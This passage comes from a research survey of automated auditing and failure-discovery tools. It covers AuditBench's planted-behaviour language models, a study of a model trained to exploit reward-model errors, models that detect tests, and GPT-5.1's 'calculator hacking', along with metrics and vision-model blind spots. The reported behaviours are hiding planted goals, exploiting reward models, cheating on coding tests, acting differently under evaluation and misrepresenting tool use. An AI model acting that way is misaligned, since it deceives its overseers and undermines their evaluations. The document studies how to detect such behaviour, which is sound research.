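The best result, 58.0%, came from having the model continue plain text. The same technique gave no improvement when the agent wrote the prompts itself, so the gain came from automating the prompts.

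### The planting method matters more than the tool

The 58.0% averages very different results. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised training against confessions and 82.6% after KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. A likely reason for the gap is that continuing a plain document closely resembles the document training.

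The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group (documents and supervised training) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and KTO). In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

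Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that has picked up an unintended behaviour. If it is the hardest group, developers would gain almost nothing from any of these tools.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains an add-on that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. The investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs on average with this add-on, and 53% with the next-best tool. These figures come from an earlier version of the AuditBench models, so the 59% is not directly comparable with 58.0%.

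### When the agent has the evidence and misses the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often did not lead to successful audits, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered the manual version of plain-text continuation, which has no automated prompts, the agent never used it. The automated version reliably revealed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but agents with the manual version found them in only about 15% of runs.

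A tool can also draw attention away from better leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the audited model about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read the summaries used some of their messages to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone hardly ever raised. Petri helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs instead of 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, so it was looking for a different kind of problem than most of the planted ones. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also concludes that a Petri auditor's results can be sensitive to the information it is given.

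In other runs, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A sparse autoencoder detected features related to competitive programming in this model, but agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code.

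The same kind of tool worked well when its output suggested an obvious topic. For a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder returned features related to AI governance and regulation. In the easiest group, agents with this tool found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for agents with chat alone.

### One correct guess in ten

AuditBench counts a run as successful if any of the agent's guesses is right, so it doesn't measure precision. An agent that lists the planted behaviour and nine false ones gets the same credit as one that reports only the planted behaviour. If every run ended with ten guesses and each successful run contained one correct guess, a 58.0% success rate would mean that only 5.8% of guesses were correct. The judge rejects vague guesses, so a successful run includes at least one fairly specific description, but the developer would still have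 to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

The instructions encourage long lists of guesses, recommending that the agent keep less certain ones and finish close to the limit if the evidence supports that many. This makes sense when missing the behaviour is the worst outcome, but some successes may come from guessing common problems. An agent that knows the field could list "flatters the user" without any evidence. Running the agent on the unmodified Llama and comparing its guesses with all 14 behaviours would show how often this happens.

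The known answer may be unreliable too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. Only 7 of the 13 passed. When an agent misses a behaviour, the reason may therefore be that the model rarely shows it. This result doesn't directly apply to the main AuditBench results, which use Llama, because all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified Llama.

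### From planted behaviours to unplanted goals

AuditBench's agent has several advantages that a real auditor would lack. Each planted behaviour can be described in a sentence, because the researchers started from a description. Each model has only one planted behaviour, as did most of SAIA's test models. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours trained in by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

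The agent's instructions also state that the model has a planted behaviour. An agent with the same instructions would probably return a list of suspicions about a harmless model too, so a developer couldn't treat the list as evidence that anything was wrong.

Finding an unintended goal is even harder. An audit needs inputs on which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour. It also needs an auditing model that generates the unintended goal as a hypothesis, and a test that distinguishes this goal from others that fit the same evidence.

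In CoinRun, moving the coin produced inputs that revealed the difference in behaviour. A language model may show such a difference only with an unusual user or request. Agents that could only chat with the model that praises Anthropic researchers rarely discovered this behaviour. When the model had received supervised training against confessing, agents succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that had it write users' messages, because some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. That clue came from the fine-tuning data, and an unplanned goal might not leave such a direct clue. Several comparison tools missed the assumption that the user is a woman, which also appeared on very few ordinary prompts.

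Even the right input may fail to reveal a hidden behaviour if the audited model can recognise it as a test and behaves better as a result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

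Thinking of which unintended goal to look for is a separate problem, as shown by the agents that mistook enthusiasm for sycophancy. Tools like BLOOM-WILT leave this step to the user.

An auditor needs an experiment like the permeable wall to tell one possible goal from another. AuditBench doesn't require this, because the judge already has the answer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) comes closer by planting a goal instead of a single behaviour. The researchers taught a model about errors in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. We would expect this if the model had the goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, but not if it had only learned a list of habits. Four human teams investigated the model without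 knowing its goal, and three of them uncovered it.

### Findings that nobody planted

The strongest case from a released model is "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit would have detected the behaviour before release.

Their method starts with real conversations from an earlier model. It cuts each one off after a message from the user and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Users have already supplied the prompts, so nobody has to invent the right situation. The resulting description is specific enough for a developer to check by counting how often the behaviour occurs. In GPT-5.4, it appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 replies.

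AuditBench also produced an accidental finding, with better evidence about its cause. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 records of investigations for behaviour that they hadn't planted. It found that some audited models finished their reply and then wrote the user's next message. This occurred in about 20% of the records, almost all from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced it to faulty training data, in which an average of 11% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% of test replies to 0.6%.

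Such findings need checking, because the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of the other unplanned behaviours flagged by the same scan, even after generating about 17,000 new replies.

Other findings are less clearly new. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and decide whether ChatGPT had caused it, without giving them a list of failures to look for. In one conversation, the judges found that the assistant had ended almost every message with the same optional offer for eight turns, until the user told it to stop. They also found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already complained about or OpenAI had already announced. These matches are evidence that the judges are accurate, but not that they can find unknown failures.

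The announcement of *Petri* reports deception, subversion of oversight and whistleblowing in tests of 14 frontier models. Nobody had planted these behaviours, but the 111 seed instructions came from people who had chosen what to explore. The tests therefore mostly provided evidence about problems that people already suspected.

Overall scores in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are even weaker evidence of discovery. They help to compare models but don't identify new failures. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, while its card for Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression on the same kind of audit.

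The best argument against counting calculator hacking is that OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it tested whether the audit would have found it. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 models they studied, so the audit's record is one success in one attempt. That record would not include any failure that both the audit and OpenAI missed.

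The method might not have found the same behaviour in a later model. For GPT-5.4, the simulated conversations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times too few, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions closely enough. At the predicted rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases, fewer than the ten the researchers assume their audit needs to be certain of noticing a new behaviour. A rarer failure, occurring in one conversation in 10 million, has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

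OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that employees using a model built for long tasks encountered new failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

Calculator hacking, the invented user messages and the edited model's habit of bringing up Albania should still count as unplanted behaviours that automated auditing can detect, but none of them shows that an audit can identify an unintended goal. GPT-5.1 might have done arithmetic in the browser because it had learned to use that tool as often as possible, to appear to have done research, or to get sums right with whatever was available. Giving the model an ordinary calculator as well would begin to separate these explanations. If it switched to the calculator, accuracy would be the more likely goal.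 If it kept using the browser, the auditor would need another test to tell the other two apart.

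## How failure descriptions are scored and what the scores miss

The scores in these cases measure five different things, and D3's 76% isn't on the same scale as AuditBench's 58%. D3 succeeded if one of its five descriptions meant nearly the same as a human one. AuditBench's agent succeeded if one of up to ten guesses captured a planted behaviour. Other cases don't compare descriptions with a known answer.

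| Question | Examples | What a high score rewards | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description match a known answer? | D3, VisDiff, AuditBench | Naming a failure or difference that researchers had already listed | Real failures missing from the list, and often the false descriptions reported beside the right one |
| Does it separate two sets? | D5, Bias-to-Text, VisDiff's ranking | A property that is more common in one set | How often matching cases fail, and which part of a long description is true |
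| Does it predict responses to new inputs? | SAIA | Test inputs that get the expected response | Another feature that changes along with the named one |
| Does it interest a reader? | D5's novelty ratings | Specific, surprising wording | Whether the description is true, or already known |
| Does it help a repair? | Clarify, Bias-to-Text | Selecting examples that deserve more weight in training | Whether the words name what those examples have in common |

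A description's ability to separate two sets is much better evidence when it is tested on held-out data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* does this, but Bias-to-Text does not. Some headline numbers measure something other than the quality of descriptions. The failure rate that Huang and colleagues report for ProbeLLM measures how well its search finds wrong answers, and OpenBias's score measures how uneven a set of pictures is.

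### Two descriptions of the same errors

In this invented example, a classifier misclassifies 100 of 1,000 bird photographs. The broad description "birds in front of trees" fits 300 photographs, including 60 of the errors. The narrow description "gulls in front of bamboo" fits 10, including 8 of the errors.

Precision is the share of matching photographs that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the description matches. Lift is precision divided by the overall error rate, which is 10% here.

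| Score | Broad description | Narrow description | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60/300 = 20% | 8/10 = 80% | Narrow |
| Recall | 60/100 = 60% | 8/100 = 8% | Broad |
| Lift | 20%/10% = 2 | 80%/10% = 8 | Narrow |
| D5's validity | 0.33 | 0.08 | Broad |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.54 | Broad |
| Accuracy gap | 10 points | 70 points | Narrow |

A tool that ranks by validity or AUC would put the broad description first. Johnson and colleagues would reject the broad description because its gap is below their 20-point threshold, and they would leave the narrow one untested because they require at least 15 matching images. That minimum is reasonable, since 8 errors out of 10 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 44% to 97%.

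Which description is better depends on how it will be used. A warning to users needs high precision, but recall may matter more when deciding which training images to collect. The same problem arises with real data in Clarify, where Lee and colleagues list two "best" phrases for each participant, one chosen by worst-group accuracy and the other by error score.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, recommend setting minimums for both recall, which they call coverage, and the error ratio, which is the number of errors per correct answer among the matching cases. They use a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means that the model fails at least a third of the matching cases. The broad description (0.25) would fall below this minimum, and the narrow one (4.0) would easily exceed it. They add that a lower ratio could still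 justify a warning in medical diagnosis.

### Two benchmarks of real failures

Researchers built the failures in Waterbirds and AuditBench on purpose. Two other benchmarks rely mainly on errors in vision models that nobody planted.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced one of these benchmarks in *SliceLens* (December 2025) and later renamed it GESD. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three senior computer vision researchers studied the pooled errors and wrote 42 descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to descriptions and correcting the boxes and outlines that mark each object.

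Finally, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the 42 groups with the correct answer. This ensures that the answer key covers every remaining error, but it deletes any failure the experts overlooked, so a tool can't get credit for finding it. It also removes isolated errors, which probably makes the task easier than auditing a detector's unedited output.

GESD's main metric is again Precision@10, and the detection results also cover a tool's five and twenty best-matching examples.

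| Tool | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted for detection | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug2, using GPT | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2, using Gemini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The first version of the paper reported a much larger lead for GH-ESD, 0.73 against 0.31, because it did not include HiBug2. When both tools use the same Gemini model, GH-ESD and HiBug2 score almost the same on the top five examples, and GH-ESD's advantage appears further down the list. For segmentation, GH-ESD scored 0.81, but there is no competing result.

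*GH-ESD* also reports results for each of the tool's two sources of hypotheses used alone. Precision@10 was 0.62 with hypotheses from a language model that had read only a short description of the task, and 0.21 with hypotheses based on captions of the images. In the first case, the tool still used the images to find matches, but guessing the usual difficulties of object detection was enough to come within 0.01 of HiBug2's score. GESD therefore rewards general knowledge of how detectors fail, which the experts who wrote its answer key also had.

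GH-ESD's verifier rejected "very distant cars", a seemingly obvious failure, because errors did not become consistently more common as image regions fitted the description better. Testing for this trend improved F1 by an average of only 3.7% over a simple cut-off on the error rate.

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, use the model's measured performance to determine the correct failure descriptions, instead of having experts write them. They start with a list of sentences, such as "An image taken at night", and count a sentence as a true failure description if the model's average performance on matching images is below its overall average by a set margin. They apply this to existing datasets: ImageNet; NICO++, which shows animals, plants and vehicles in various settings; and three sets of street scenes. The NICO++ failures are partly planted, because the classifiers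 were trained on images that mostly showed each class in one setting. The street-scene model was trained only on clear daytime pictures of European cities.

Four metrics then measure the share of reported sentences that describe true failures, the share of difficult images that the reported sentences fit, the share of true failure sentences that were reported, and the overlap between the reported and true lists. Missed failures and false reports both lower the overlap.

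Csurka and colleagues tested several simple methods that group images the model is unsure about, and none did best on every dataset. Most results appear only as charts. Describing each difficult group by itself produced sentences that fit the images well but often didn't explain why the model failed. Comparing the group with a similar, easier one usually helped. In one test with five true sentences, about tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow, the best methods found four but also reported many false ones.

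The calculated answers depend heavily on the dataset. Fog counted as a failure in two sets of street scenes but not in the third, ACDC, whose pictures were all taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. This is probably because the average score on ACDC is already low, so fog doesn't stand out. A developer who used only ACDC might wrongly conclude that fog is harmless.

The answer key also contains mistakes, because vision-language models decided which images matched most of the street-scene sentences. On one dataset with human labels, they missed 62% of the true matches. A list written by GPT-3.5 included the synonyms "taken at night", "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight", so a tool that reported only one of them appeared to miss the others.

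### Whether LLM judges agree with people

Stringham and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, rate from 1 to 5 how well generated descriptions matched known failures in school mathematics and exam questions. Its ratings agreed closely with one person's (weighted kappa 0.84). This is encouraging, but the comparison used only one human judge and descriptions from one method.

LLM judges are less dependable on harder questions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies explanations of components inside language models, a closely related task. Agreement between LLM judges and people, measured by kappa, was 0.75 on the quality of a description but 0.48 on whether the plan for validating it was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans. An LLM judge may therefore be adequate for comparing a description with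 a reference, but a poor substitute for a person in deciding whether a test could disprove the description.

A score can measure the wrong thing even when the judge is accurate. Csurka and colleagues point out that VisDiff's GPT-4 judge can confirm that two image sets differ, but not that the difference is related to a model's failures.

Stringham and colleagues' own benchmark gives each known failure the rating of its best-matching description and doesn't penalise false descriptions. In six of seven comparisons, GPT-4o given only the wrong answers beat a version of D5 that also used correct answers. Correct answers help a tool avoid describing properties that are just as common when the model succeeds, but the benchmark gives no credit for avoiding them. The highest average rating for any method, 4.53, came from a set of mathematics questions in which all five subjects counted as known failures,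 so listing the subjects would have been enough to score well.

### Whether people can predict failures from descriptions

In the study by Johnson and colleagues, people wrote the descriptions, and how closely a description fit the images they had seen did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two tools' groups.

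This matters for newer tools that search for coherent groups. Yu, Zou and colleagues (*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2026) optimise a geometric measure of coherence together with the error rate. Their measure differs from a count of matching images, so Johnson and colleagues' result may not apply to it. But a group that is easier to describe can still lead to a false description, which can only be checked on new images.

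The result also depends on how the new images are chosen. Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of using CLIP to find test images for five descriptions. On the images that a person confirmed as matches, the detector was 47% accurate when they came from the ordinary search and 30% accurate when they came from a search that contrasted the description with the object's name alone. Their main conclusions held with either search, but an individual description could pass with one and fail with the other.

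Other studies have people read descriptions instead of writing them. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people rules about when to rely on GPT-3.5 for multiple-choice exam questions. People who used the model got about 75% right with or without the teaching. The researchers suggest this was partly because the model was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone. A person who recognises that the model is likely to fail may still not know the answer.

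Stringham and colleagues repeated the study with the same descriptions but measured whether people could predict the model's failures. Twenty participants made predictions for 20 questions, read the descriptions, and then made predictions for the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009).

| Subject | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
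|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy rose in ten subjects and fell in four. Where it fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. So a description can be true of the model and still mislead a reader who interprets it too broadly.

The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without being taught, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the taught failures. Participants may have learned to trust the model when no description applied, or they may have reconsidered their first answers. They were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, so the results may not apply to ordinary users.

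### Why novelty is the weakest measurement

D5's raters judged whether somebody could have thought of a hypothesis in five minutes. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares the improved version of VibeCheck with the sparse-autoencoder method, using three language models to rate how interesting each hypothesis is. The paper treats only the relative rankings as informative. Both approaches measure how surprising a hypothesis seems to a rater, and neither checks it against what the developers knew.

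A failure description can be surprising even if the failure is already on a developer's list of bugs. A description can also be new but dull. For example, Kempf and colleagues describe the Gemini preview's increased use of tables as previously undocumented, although they consider superficial formatting differences of little help to a practitioner.

In a direct test of novelty, developers would list the failures they expect before the audit, and the score would be the number of true descriptions the audit reports that aren't on the list. The evaluations of D5, SAIA and Clarify don't include this comparison. GH-ESD's results suggest an easier one, in which a language model guesses failures from the task description alone and the tool's findings count as novel only if they differ from those guesses.

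### Why missed failures cannot be counted

A developer can estimate how many of a tool's descriptions are false by testing them. Estimating how many failures the tool missed requires the total:

$$\text{share of failures found}=\frac{\text{found}}{\text{found}+\text{missed}}.$$

For an ordinary model, nobody knows the second term in the denominator. Both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender, and Kempf and colleagues could tell only because the assumption had been planted. They acknowledge that their metrics evaluate only the differences a tool reports.

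Exhaustive annotation also gives a total number of failures, but only for a particular dataset and list, and the total depends on how finely the list divides the failures. "Waterbirds on land" could be one failure, or two if bamboo and broadleaf forest count separately. *GH-ESD* notes that reported groups can split or merge the known ones, so recall depends on the rule for matching reported groups to known ones.

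On a labelled test set, a developer can count the errors that fit none of the descriptions. Some of these will be isolated mistakes, but others may share a cause that nobody has named. The count also leaves out failures on inputs outside the test set.

Planting failures lets researchers know how many a tool should find, but planted failures may not resemble natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines 468 records in which an AI agent failed and an annotation marks the step where it went wrong. Researchers had injected the error in 148 of them. In these, a simple classifier that used only the wording of each step found the marked step 64% of the time, compared with 45% for one that used structural features, such as who had written the step. In the natural failures, the wording classifier did no better than the structural one (58% against 63%). Injected errors seem to leave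 clues in the wording more often than natural errors do, so a tool's success on planted failures could overstate how many natural ones it would find.

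## Errors that come from the auditing model

Many false failure descriptions start with a mistake by the auditing model. Most tools chain several models, so a mistake in the first step can reach the developer unless a later step corrects it.

### One error from caption to report

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 waterbird photographs wrong because it struggles with birds seen from behind. Many of those birds happen to stand among tall brown reeds, which appear in 40% of the misclassified photographs and 15% of the others. None of the photographs shows a fence.

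A captioning model leaves out which way each bird is facing and mistakes the reeds for a fence, writing "a bird next to a wooden fence". The proposer receives only the captions. Fences are more common in the captions of misclassified images, so it writes "misclassifies waterbirds near wooden fences, perhaps because fences suggest farmland", and nothing in the captions contradicts this.

The verifier then checks every photograph for a fence. If it also mistakes reeds for fences, it finds them in 40% of the errors and 15% of the correct cases, which gives an AUC of

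$$\frac{1+(0.40-0.15)}{2}=0.625$$

and a p-value far below one in a million. New photographs from the same source would give a similar result, because they contain reeds too. The developer therefore gets a false description that has passed both a significance test and a held-out test.

A person who looked at the photographs would soon correct "fences" to "reeds". The corrected description would predict errors, but it would still miss their cause, the viewpoint, because the captions never mentioned it.

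### Details the auditing model does not see

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well vision-language models notice small details across two images. In *VDiff-Bench*, a model answers 1,756 questions by choosing among a real difference, two false ones and "no difference". *DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026) uses larger images and has 765 questions about details that cover less than 5% of the picture. Some of these questions are about a difference, and others are about something the images share, such as the same kind of object in two unrelated scenes. A proposer needs to notice both differences and similarities to work out what a classifier's errors have in common.

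| Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| *VDiff-Bench*, all questions | 89.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | not reported |
| *VDiff-Bench*, object appears or disappears | 79.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | not reported |
| Li and Peng, all questions | 58.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 98.3% |
| Li and Peng, change in colour, material or shape | 49.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 97.6% |
| Li and Peng, same kind of object in two scenes | 63.6% (three models tied) | 99.1% |

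Auditing is harder than these tests in one respect, because the auditing model has no list of options that includes the right answer. The wording of the options in *VDiff-Bench* also reveals some answers. A baseline that used only capitalisation and punctuation scored 61.2% on objects that appear or disappear, while GPT-5.4 scored 61.7% with the images.

The gap between models and people on DiCoBench may overstate the difference in what they can perceive. Models had to answer immediately with a single letter, while people could take as long as they needed. People's lead shrank when they had a time limit. Li and Peng also cropped some images around the relevant detail, which greatly improved the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Enlarging the crops helped even more. An auditing tool could use close-ups in the same way, although people had marked where to look in this experiment. Newer models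 may do better.

An auditing model can score well on average and still be very weak at one task. Grok 4.3 scored 67.3% on *VDiff-Bench* overall but only 5.3% on noise added to a photograph, usually because it answered "no difference". A tool built on that model would probably miss a classifier's failures on grainy images. Models are also weak at counting. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that no model exceeded 60% at counting objects in images. Their questions came from students who had looked for problems that models got wrong, so the scores are lower than they would be on typical questions.

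### Blind spots inherited from CLIP

Models that share components can share blind spots, and many auditing tools use CLIP. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a system that finds CLIP's blind spots automatically. It looks for pairs of sentences that CLIP represents almost identically but another text model represents differently, which means CLIP must have represented at least one of them badly. GPT-4 then used these pairs to describe 14 kinds of failure, including ignoring negation and confusing "a few books" with "many books". Image generators made errors on 80.0% of the new pairs written from these descriptions, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. A verifier that uses CLIP could have the same blind spots and, for example, give pictures full of water a high score for "waterbirds without water".

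*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the idea to images. It collected image pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the models tested scored below that.

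GPT-4 sorted CLIP's difficulties into nine types, and larger CLIP-style models improved on only two of them. None of the ten models tested got more than 26.7% of orientation pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, which contains CLIP's image encoder, tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Nine types are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the shared encoder makes shared errors likely. This matters for auditing because OpenBias relies on LLaVA-1.5, and VisDiff tried it as an alternative to CLIP for ranking.

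Since then, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, have found that the language part of a CLIP-based model can largely make up for weakened visual features. Recent models also do well on some of the old problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 88.6% of the position questions in *VDiff-Bench* correctly, though these differ from the 2024 questions. Tools that use CLIP similarity directly, such as Bias-to-Text and Clarify, don't benefit from this progress because they have no language model to compensate for CLIP's weaknesses.

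Other gaps may be harder to close. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) shows that a model can fail to recognise a concept that its vision and language parts each represent, if the concept was missing from the data used to connect those parts. The paper conjectures that larger models alone will not solve such problems.

### Details the auditing model invents

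*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that Domino described a group of Waterbirds images with the word "mammoths", though none of them contained a mammoth. Another description mentioned "coast guards", who were also absent from the images. Domino retrieves the phrases nearest to each group of images, and some phrase is always nearest even if none fits, so it can produce a fluent description with no basis in the images. Eyuboglu and colleagues evaluated Domino's descriptions by checking whether the correct name was among the top few, so a wrong phrase such as "mammoths" elsewhere in the list would not have lowered the score.

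In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran two versions of Domino on ImageNet classifiers. In one version, 61.6% of the descriptions were nonsensical or about the wrong object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". In the other, which used a captioning model, 33.3% were.

Newer models can invent more believable details. On *VDiff-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a false difference in 8.3% of questions and "no difference" in 1.6%. LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, chose "no difference" more often (43.1%) than a false difference (21.1%). Every pair in the benchmark contains a real change, so it doesn't measure how often a model would report a difference between identical images. Li and Peng found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did this, although its most common error was overlooking details.

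Some invented details come from a model's learned associations rather than from the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises studies in which models followed the text when it conflicted with the image, and in which they gave the same answers after researchers had completely blurred the picture. A captioning model that associates gulls with the sea could therefore mention water when describing a photograph of a gull in a car park.

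### Hypotheses it never considers

Tong and colleagues also asked language models to name CLIP's failures without showing them any sentence pairs. The models named only 2 of the 14 failures, and only 29.3% of the new pairs written from their descriptions confused CLIP. The failures found also depended on which collection of sentences the examples came from. One collection revealed CLIP's confusion about time, and another its confusion about numbers.

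Those models date from 2023, and a current model may have been trained on text about CLIP's weaknesses. That knowledge would not help it audit a new model whose failures nobody has written about. SAIA's lower scores on detectors that went against a stereotype also suggest that unusual hypotheses are harder for an auditing model to come up with.

A proposer may also miss a failure because the relevant feature has no common name. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that success on visual questions depends on whether the target has a name. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* gives texture and orientation as examples of features that are hard to put into words.

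### Tests that confirm what it already believes

Suppose an auditing model describes a classifier's failure as "gulls in front of bamboo", when the classifier actually fails on gulls in front of anything green. Ten more pictures of gulls in front of bamboo would all seem to confirm the description. The auditing model would have to test gulls in front of grass or a hedge to find that the description is too narrow.

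Few studies directly measure how often agents make this mistake, though MAIA once accepted an explanation after generating a single picture. Gao and colleagues provide evidence of a related bias in their tool, AdaVision. A person names a topic and labels the audited model's answers, and AdaVision then retrieves more images that resemble the failures. Users found almost twice as many failures this way as with an ordinary search, but the method makes a topic look more difficult than it is.

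To measure the real failure rates, the researchers retrieved new images using only the name of each topic. An ImageNet classifier failed on 28.5% of them, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photographs of the same objects. Most images that fit the topics therefore caused no error, although a user who had just collected eight to ten failures on one topic could easily have assumed that most would.

### Words from outside the audited model

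Konforti and colleagues object to outside explanations because the audited model may have computed its answer from something other than what the words describe. This objection would apply even if the auditing model interpreted every image correctly. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Bias-to-Text gave the keyword "native" and Domino gave "man". Neither keyword explained the errors, and a developer who acted on them could have made the classifier's bias worse.

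Their alternative, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models, which base each label only on predicted concepts. The researchers can therefore change one concept and measure the effect on the label. If $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$ and $\hat y$ is the predicted distribution over labels, the score is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y),$$

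where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the labels shift when the concept is set to absent (0) or present (1). CB-SLICE selects the concepts with the highest average scores in each class, groups the misclassified images by those concepts, and names the concepts that best explain each group.

This separates two kinds of failure that outside descriptions often mix up. In the first, the model gets a concept wrong. When adding two handwritten digits, for example, it read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In the second, it gets the important concepts right but fails because it has rarely seen them together. A developer could respond to the first with more varied examples of the digit 3, and to the second with more examples of the rare combination.

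If the model is completely certain about a concept, the score $T_i$ is zero for that image, even if the concept is wrong and caused the error.

CB-SLICE also did well at finding known failures, with a Precision@10 of 83% on Waterbirds, compared with 62% for Domino on the same type of model. Other researchers have reported 100% for Domino on Waterbirds. Domino may have scored lower here because Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where waterbirds on land are rare.

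CB-SLICE requires the developer to train a special model and label its concepts, which for Waterbirds meant 112 bird features and the backgrounds. It can't name a cause outside this list. Its explanations also apply only to the special model, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same images may fail for different reasons.

A developer can test a description of a model's behaviour without access to the model's internals. For example, participants in the study by Gao and colleagues audited a commercial object detector from Google and found that it missed stop signs partly covered by snow. Anyone can check this with new photographs, and it matters for driving regardless of what the detector computes internally. This kind of testing is convincing when the goal is to predict failures, but less so when the goal is to explain them, because two explanations can predict the same errors on every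 image the developer has.

### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| A different model as verifier | Mistakes that only the first model makes | Mistakes that both models make |
| Several captioning models | Details that one captioner omits or invents | Details that all of them omit |
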